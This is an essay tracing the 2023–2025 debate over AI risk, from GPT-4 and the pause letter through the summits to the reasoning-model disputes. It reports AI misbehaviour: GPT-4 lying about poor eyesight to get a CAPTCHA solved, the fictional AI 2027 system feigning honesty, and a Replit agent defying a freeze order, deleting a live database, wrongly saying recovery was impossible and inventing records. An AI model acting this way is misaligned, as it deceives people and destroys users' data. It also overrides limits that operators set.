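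OpenAI announced a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. It scored about 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam used by many American states, which OpenAI put near the 90th percentile. The previous model had scored about 213, near the 10th. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later found the percentile misleading because it compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with July test-takers, he put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and near the 48th on the essays. GPT-4's score was still high enough to pass and far above the previous model's.

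OpenAI's own account of GPT-4's risks contained evidence for both sides. In one test, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers had helped it, and they found that it could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI also warned that hallucinations may become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it. David Parnas had made the same argument about programs that almost always work.

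### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an alleged injury on a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could find. When Castel asked for copies, Mata's lawyers sent texts that ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT had also generated replies stating that the cases "indeed exist" and were in the main legal databases, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

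Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told Judge Castel on 8 June that he had thought ChatGPT was a search engine, Inner City Press (2023) reported from the hearing. Two weeks later Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of one of six nonexistent opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

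Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in lawyers using AI, but wrote that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role", according to LawSites' *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023). Steptoe's *Judge Castel sanctions lawyers who submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT* adds that he would not have punished the lawyers in this case if they had admitted the mistake at once.

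The case closely fits the incompetence view. The system was wrong, and experienced people trusted it and checked its answers only by asking it again. They would not have trusted a cruder program that wrote gibberish.

### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March and now has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood us with propaganda and untruth, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two concerns belong to the competence view. They also called for work to make existing systems more accurate and robust, which would mainly reduce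 the dangers of incompetence.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of which danger someone feared. Murray asked computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, about the letter, and two of them had almost the same worry. Padhraic Smyth, who signed it, worried that nobody understood the models' limits and that they confidently generated text that was completely wrong. Sameer Singh did not sign, because he thought the real danger was that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to use in critical applications but less reliable than they seemed.

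The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks, and the paper's four authors objected within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for machine-made text and images, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, they attributed the harms to people and corporations, and named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

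None of these would go away if language models stopped making mistakes, and better models might make the second and third worse. So although the authors rejected the fear of "powerful digital minds", their complaint was mainly about who owned the systems and what the owners did, not that the systems were incompetent.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute described the pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to measure than power, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

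Eliezer Yudkowsky also declined to sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his 29 March essay in Time, he warned that a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, track every advanced chip, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even if that risked war.

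Readers on LessWrong, who had known his argument for years, disagreed over whether this was a call for violence or an ordinary description of how states enforce treaties. One complained that no argument was rigorous enough to justify saying with certainty that everyone would die. Another put the risk at about 1 per cent and thought a ban would cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would delay medical progress. Someone replied that 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. That is a good argument for research, but the case for a ban depends on how many people would die because of the delay.

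No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter. But in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government to help prepare for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### Why Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for making them succeed. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers, in an article reprinted as *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023). Hinton had not signed the pause letter or a milder one from leaders of the AAAI.

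Geoffrey Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had previously thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that.

Part of his reason was what the models could do. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that PaLM, a Google language model, impressed him by explaining why a joke was funny. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also told a conference that models like GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. He suspected that their way of learning might be better than ours. The comparison shows that the models store knowledge compactly. It is weaker evidence of better learning than it sounds, because they were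 trained on vastly more text than any person could read, and a child learns to talk from far fewer words.

His other reason came from his research. Trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power, made him appreciate what digital machines can do. Each piece of analog hardware is slightly different, so what one has learned can't simply be copied to another. Digital copies of a model are identical, so they can share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each read 10,000 different pages, each can work out how its connections should change, and all of them can then adopt the combined changes. Every copy has then learned from 10 million pages, whereas people have to pass on what they know a sentence at a time.

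This is a stronger argument, since companies already trained models in roughly this way. But it is about how fast machines can learn and doesn't address what they will do with the knowledge. On that question, Hinton relied on Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's older argument that control is useful for almost any goal. He also expected people to let machines set their own subgoals.

Hinton seems to have already doubted that superintelligent machines would be safe. In November 2015 the New Yorker quoted him as expecting human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and as saying that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and "we could worry about it later". Technical progress led him to expect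 it sooner, and there is no sign that an open letter or a famous endorsement played any part.

Hinton was more concerned about AI's other dangers than his public focus on the existential threat suggested. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, he said that he had left Google because he was old, and had used the occasion to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because many people dismissed it as science fiction, while they already recognised the other dangers. He still called misuse and job losses very urgent.

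### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leader of Meta, which owns Facebook, signed the statement.

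The sentence didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so it covered a misaligned superintelligence, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and Alan Bundy's dumb machine with missiles. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was short so that experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could all sign. He also called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. If he was right, some people who seemed to have suddenly changed their minds had only become willing to speak publicly.

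Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that if the company heads believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair test of sincerity for someone who expects catastrophe next year, but many signatories expected the danger later. A company that thinks the race is dangerous may also prefer to stay in it rather than leave it to less careful rivals, though this reasoning is also very convenient for a company that wants to carry on. Hinton thought such competition made stopping unlikely, even if it would be rational.

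Other researchers tried to avoid choosing between present and future harms. In June Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a statement on AI's harms that Gebru had also signed. Nelson also cited her working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

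### The case against alarm

The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, criticized ChatGPT in the New York Times on 8 March 2023. They argued that a language model finds patterns in enormous amounts of text but cannot explain anything, because an explanation has to rule out what could not happen. They said such a program could learn that the Earth is flat as easily as that it is round. They expected it to misread sentences like "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is too stubborn for others to talk to him. They feared that people would mistake such a machine for a thinking one and that science and ethics would suffer.

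Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and found that it usually gave the right meaning. Hinton replied that AI researchers in the 1970s had accepted that a program understood language if it could follow an instruction to move a block, but critics now dismissed much more impressive performances as mere statistics. The sentence was a poor test, and later models have proved new theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't reason about what must be true. Chomsky's warning about misplaced trust still holds, as Schwartz's experience shows.

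In May, the Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) listed Elon Musk, Chomsky and Henry Kissinger as people "sounding alarms" about AI. Musk feared that machines would become too intelligent, while Chomsky feared that people would mistake them for intelligent ones.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In response to the extinction statement, he said it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for a machine as clever as a dog. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire, he said, because they evolved as a social species, and they would build machines to do what people wanted.

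LeCun was right that intelligence does not require a lust for power, but the subgoal argument does not assume one. Hinton also thought that a working robot would need some sense of self-preservation to avoid damaging itself, and that this could lead it to develop desires of its own. Neither man had much evidence in 2023. Hobbyists had just released Auto-GPT, which turned GPT-4 into an agent by feeding its plans back to it, but it mostly got stuck in loops. Whether machines can match a dog is a poor test of when to start worrying, because later systems have proved theorems without a dog's grasp of the physical world.

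Pedro Domingos, who had joked in 2015 that computers were too stupid and had already taken over the world, wrote in the Portuguese newspaper Expresso in June 2023 that he knew of no harm from excessive intelligence. If he meant harm from a machine that outwitted its makers, he was right. But people who feared superintelligence didn't expect such cases in 2023 either, because no superintelligence existed. The lack of cases is evidence only against the view that much weaker machines would already be escaping human control. It was, however, a good reason to spend money on the harms already seen in courts and hospitals.

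Nature's editors argued in June 2023, in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They added that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, had similarly replied to Hinton that AI's real risks were already here and that science fiction was distracting people from them.

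Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editors had failed to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Discussing an imaginary extinction risk would waste some attention, but if the risk is real and an influential journal persuades governments to ignore it, the loss could be permanent. This argument doesn't justify discussing every conceivable catastrophe, but extinction from AI had a better claim to attention than most because Hinton and Bengio took it seriously. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, denied that people had to choose between addressing current problems and preventing extinction, because work on current problems could also help with the latter.

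Both sides were making a measurable claim about attention, but in 2023 neither had much data. Later experiments, covered below, tested whether one fear crowds out another. The editors' claim about regulation also doesn't fit well with the summer of 2023, when some of the most prominent warnings came with requests for new rules.

### Who gains from a frightening product

The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it to write fake news or spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that treats a seller's boasts as true and merely presents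 them as alarming.

In 2023 critics added that companies wanted to hold back their rivals. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Diomidis Spinellis pointed out that the pause would give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company two weeks before its date. In 2021 his foundation was the largest listed donor to the institute behind the letter, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

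Critics of OpenAI, by contrast, suspected that it wanted rules that smaller firms could not afford to follow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the pause letter but signed the extinction statement. In May he told the Senate that he supported licences for the most powerful models. In June, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That October, Andrew Ng said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same purpose.

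The European lobbying is the best of this evidence because it shows OpenAI resisting a specific burden while calling for regulation in general. It fits less well with the theory that OpenAI wanted strict rules to shut out competitors, since the company was trying to weaken some rules.

There was also evidence against the charge. Altman had written in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton told Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory. Few people at the leading labs signed the pause letter, and many who signed the extinction statement were academics. Yudkowsky's proposal would have shut down the companies' main business.

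LeCun also had an interest, because his employer, Meta, was giving away its language models and a licensing requirement could have made that impossible. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his employer should discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason. Self-interest probably helps to explain which rules each company favoured, but it doesn't explain the fear itself well, because philosophers and a small nonprofit had been spreading it since before any of these companies existed.

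### Bletchley Park

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. One attendee was Aidan Gomez, who ran an AI company and had co-written the paper behind the technology in modern chatbots. Before the summit, he warned that doomsday scenarios distracted people from immediate risks such as mass-produced misinformation, according to *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*.

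The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the first day. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to be threatened by an abusive partner with fake explicit photographs. Only the first of these harms comes from a system that fails, since the image generator in the second does what its user wants.

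The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They mentioned bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content among the problems that governments needed to address, but gave most attention to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. They warned of deliberate misuse and of unintended problems of control, in which a system fails to follow human intent, and said these dangers arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction.

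## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over whether progress had stalled

Six months after the Bletchley summit, Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, one answer suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, which came from an old joke on Reddit. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) treated the suggestion as one of many pieces of bad advice. In *AI Overviews*, Google admitted to some "odd and erroneous overviews" but said that many of the screenshots being shared were fake.

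Google's program had repeated a joke from a real web page as serious advice, whereas ChatGPT had made up court cases for Roberto Mata's lawyers. Probably few people used the glue. Still, the answer appeared at the top of a page that most people trust, and after a year of warnings about extinction it made AI look ridiculous. It was weak evidence about the best models, because a company that answers billions of searches presumably has to use a cheap, fast one.

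The doubters got better evidence that November, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting diminishing returns from their efforts to build newer models. It said Google's next model was falling short of the company's expectations, Anthropic had delayed one of its models, and the labs were struggling to find fresh human writing to train on.

Some of this was predictable, because researchers had known since 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls by roughly the same fraction each time its developers multiply the training computation by ten. If that fraction were a fifth, the first tenfold increase would reduce the error from 10 to 8, and the second, which requires ten times as much computation as the first, would reduce it only from 8 to 6.4.

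But the labs had already found another way to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. So the November reports were probably right that making models larger was bringing smaller gains, but size was no longer the only source of progress.

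### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which questioned how well such models reason (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the answers might be in the training data, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces.

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's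 own agent is also there.

Each model had to write out a complete list of moves, and a simulator checked them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, solved the five-disk tower almost every time but hardly ever solved the eight-disk one. On each puzzle, every reasoning model tested fell to about zero accuracy beyond a certain level of difficulty. Near that level the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well within their length limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

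Gary Marcus was delighted by the study, and wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that if a billion-dollar system couldn't solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, the chances of such models reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but said that computers are meant to be reliable where people aren't. He wouldn't trust global infrastructure to a system that couldn't do arithmetic, and he doubted that anyone could make AI safe without first making it reliable. The programmer Simon Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) thought the study was a more thorough version of the many trick questions that language models get wrong.

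The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. The first of its two main objections was that the full answer was too long for the models to write out. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each move takes about ten. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

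Lawsen also objected that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these puzzles.

The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, but its point about the river puzzles was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than twelve disks. They stood by the rest of their results because the models failed long before reaching the token limit. By Lawsen's own estimate, a tower of eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit, yet the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves.

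Other researchers then reran the tests. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, to rule out output length as the obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that output length was not the main limit.

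On the river puzzle, Gemini did much better than the models in the Apple study. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, though a boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair per trip, in 197 crossings. But Gemini also had little trouble with small groups and a boat for two. Shojaee and colleagues had emphasized other models' failure to get three pairs across in such a boat, and that failure was evidently specific to certain models.

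The failures on the tower were real, but their cause is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from a little under 80 per cent on seven-disk puzzles to almost nothing on eight-disk ones. A constant risk of error on each move would cause a much smaller drop. A model that solved three quarters of the seven-disk puzzles, which need 127 moves, would solve about 56 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, which need about twice as many. Either Claude made errors more often as the list of moves grew, or it stopped working the moves out properly. Lawsen cites outputs in which a model broke off to avoid making the answer too long.

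In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system of language models that completed the twenty-disk tower, more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system broke the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among several attempts. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row on its own. If each move is instead decided by a majority of five attempts whose mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99 per cent. Voting wouldn't help if all five tended to make the same mistake.

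Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out letting the models write and run programs, much as a teacher bans calculators to see whether a student understands the method. That is a sensible way to study reasoning but a poor way to judge danger, because a test of what harm a system could do has to include the tools it will have.

### Gold medals and a disappointing launch

Six weeks after the Apple paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI reported a gold-level result first but had not officially entered. Olympiad problems are new each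 year and require long proofs, so neither company's model could simply have reproduced answers from its training data.

OpenAI released GPT-5 less than three weeks later, on 7 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) describes a launch marred by misleading graphs and usage limits. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users also disliked the "router", software that selected which version of the model would answer them. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, and complaints forced it to bring them back.

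Many commentators took the bad launch of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025), who had forecast an "AI winter" of little tangible progress for that year, asked whether it had arrived. According to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, Marcus told the New Yorker that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them. An academic writing in The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5 might bring an end to ever more complicated models that nobody can understand.

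New Scientist pointed to smaller gains on established tests. On one coding test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67 per cent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 per cent. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but no model can score more than 100 per cent. GPT-4 eliminated two thirds of GPT-3's errors, and GPT-5 eliminated four fifths of GPT-4's. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

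A measure without a ceiling avoids this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the programming tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This length doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress on this measure did not slow. Obsolete saw a relative slowdown because the second increase was a smaller multiple, but that increase also took five months less.

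*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) explained how tiny gains on short tests can produce large gains on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a difference that would barely show on a chart of test scores, increases that number from 69 to 693.

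"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" (2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Reasoning models were not affected by seeing their earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Because the task was extremely simple, the result is weak evidence about performance on jobs where the hard part is deciding what to do.

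The predictions of a stall proved wrong. The AI winter forecast for 2025 did not come, as was already clear from the Olympiad when the columnist asked about it. OpenAI and its rivals went on to release more capable models after GPT-5, contrary to the prediction that it would be the end of ever more complicated models. Marcus had expected language models to be useful for the next decade mainly for coding, brainstorming and writing, but within eighteen months they were proving famous conjectures. His complaint about reliability still held, since it had never depended on a stall.

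### From Bletchley to Paris

By then, governments had already moved on from the concerns of Bletchley. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, leaders talked mostly about investment, access and competition. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that gave much more space to digital divides, jobs and energy use than to losing control of machines. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security and global governance.

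A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias. So as the competence view lost official favour, governments turned to concerns about misuse and falling behind other countries rather than to the incompetence view.

Elections and rivalry with China explain governments' more relaxed approach to AI better than disappointment with the technology, which doesn't fit the dates. The Paris summit took place two weeks after the quality of DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed American investors, and six months before GPT-5 came out. Donald Trump had returned to office on the day of R1's release and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety within hours.

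GPT-5's reception gave officials a new argument. Two days after the launch, Trump's adviser on AI, David Sacks, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In July, before the launch, the chipmaker Nvidia had announced that the government would let it sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete connects Trump's decision to allow the sales with the disappointment over GPT-5, but the disappointment can at most have made an existing policy easier to defend.

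### Four accounts of the danger

Three long works published in 2025 disagreed about what the danger of AI was, and a fourth said the technology was nothing like what its sellers claimed.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Scott Alexander helped write. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that programs better than any human, and sets huge numbers of copies to work on AI research. At first research goes only about four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. Later that year a successor makes it about fifty times as fast. The successor has learned to do its work well and to appear honest, but it isn't honest. The company discovers this and must decide whether to slow down while a Chinese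 rival is only months behind. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and the machines kill nearly everyone by 2030. In the other it does, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

The danger in *AI 2027* is a misaligned machine plus a race that stops people from dealing with it. The scenario adds dates and numbers to I. J. Good's old argument, which makes it easier to check but also more likely to be wrong. If it needed five independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent. When they wrote it, Kokotajlo and his co-authors called 2027 the single most likely year, but thought the developments could easily take longer.

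Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before electric motors were much use. They expect AI to spread just as slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They worry about accidents, misuse, arms races, and the concentration of wealth and power, but regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned superintelligence as speculative. They also think that a government trying to prevent such a catastrophe by restricting AI to a few closely watched companies would make society more fragile.

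The best point in "AI as Normal Technology" is that the harm a model can do depends on where people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the paper recommends putting much of the defence elsewhere, for example in email filters. This approach works less well if AI speeds up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI agent might do that kind of redesign itself.

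In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the danger comes from how AI is trained. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it is pursuing. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, and humans then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy whatever strange tastes its training gives it, in ways that humans would not survive. They want an international ban on building one, but they don't say when the danger will arrive.

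The comparison with sweeteners shows that a training process can miss its target. It is much weaker evidence that every such process must miss by enough to kill everyone, because developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they have made and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody gets a second try with a machine that can take over. So a lot depends on whether lessons from weaker systems apply to such a machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor are far more hopeful that they do.

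Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave the strongest version of the opposite case in *The AI Con*, published in May. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated programs, that chatbots only produce plausible text, and that those who predict doom and those who predict paradise both help to sell the same product. In their view, the harm comes from employers and governments who use such programs to replace people with something worse. In 2023, for example, the American National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had just voted for a union, and direct people to a chatbot. The association had to withdraw the chatbot after it gave users advice on losing weight.

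*The AI Con*'s account of what language models can do was soon out of date, because the Olympiad results came two months later. Its account of how institutions buy software has held up better, since a manager who puts a chatbot on a helpline rarely considers whether it can prove theorems.

### Good at hard things, bad at easy ones

These writers could disagree so completely partly because the same model did some tasks well and others badly, so all of them could find examples in it. Researchers call this uneven ability the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work. On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, 84 per cent of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared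 with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used it. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, so the consultants had little warning of where GPT-4 would fail.

Reasoning models didn't remove the unevenness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 familiar puzzles, altered so that a remembered answer would be wrong. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 89 of them. In March 2026, *BrainBench* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3 per cent on a test of common sense. Giving it more time to reason raised its overall score by 3 points but lowered its score on one type of question by 20.

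Rodney Brooks warned in 2015 against reading too much into a machine's successes, but people can also read too much into its failures. A sceptic might see a model fail at an easy puzzle and conclude that hard tasks must be far beyond it. Both mistakes assume that a machine's abilities come in the same order as a person's.

When an AI system deletes a company's database by accident, it is harder to choose between the incompetence view and the competence view, because the system was capable enough to be given access but unreliable enough to make the mistake.

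In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. The agent wrote the code, ran it and managed the data, and for several days Lemkin was thrilled with it. He then told it to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

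When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Earlier, it had filled a database with some 4,000 invented people, although he had told it repeatedly, in capitals, not to make up data.

The deletion looks like a blunder. After getting no results, the agent took a drastic step that a careful programmer would have checked first. Its use of the word "panicked" isn't evidence against this, because a language model asked to explain a mistake writes what a person in that position might say. A more capable agent would probably not have deleted the database.

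The invented people are harder to explain by a lack of skill. Training that rewards work for appearing finished could lead an agent to produce data that looks right. A more capable agent would produce more convincing data, and Lemkin might have taken much longer to notice that it was fake. Nobody outside Replit could examine the agent's training, so this explanation is only a guess.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. Lemkin's written instruction had been the only safeguard against it. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an application could no longer reach the real data.

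## 2026: capable agents, insiders' warnings and the sceptics' answers

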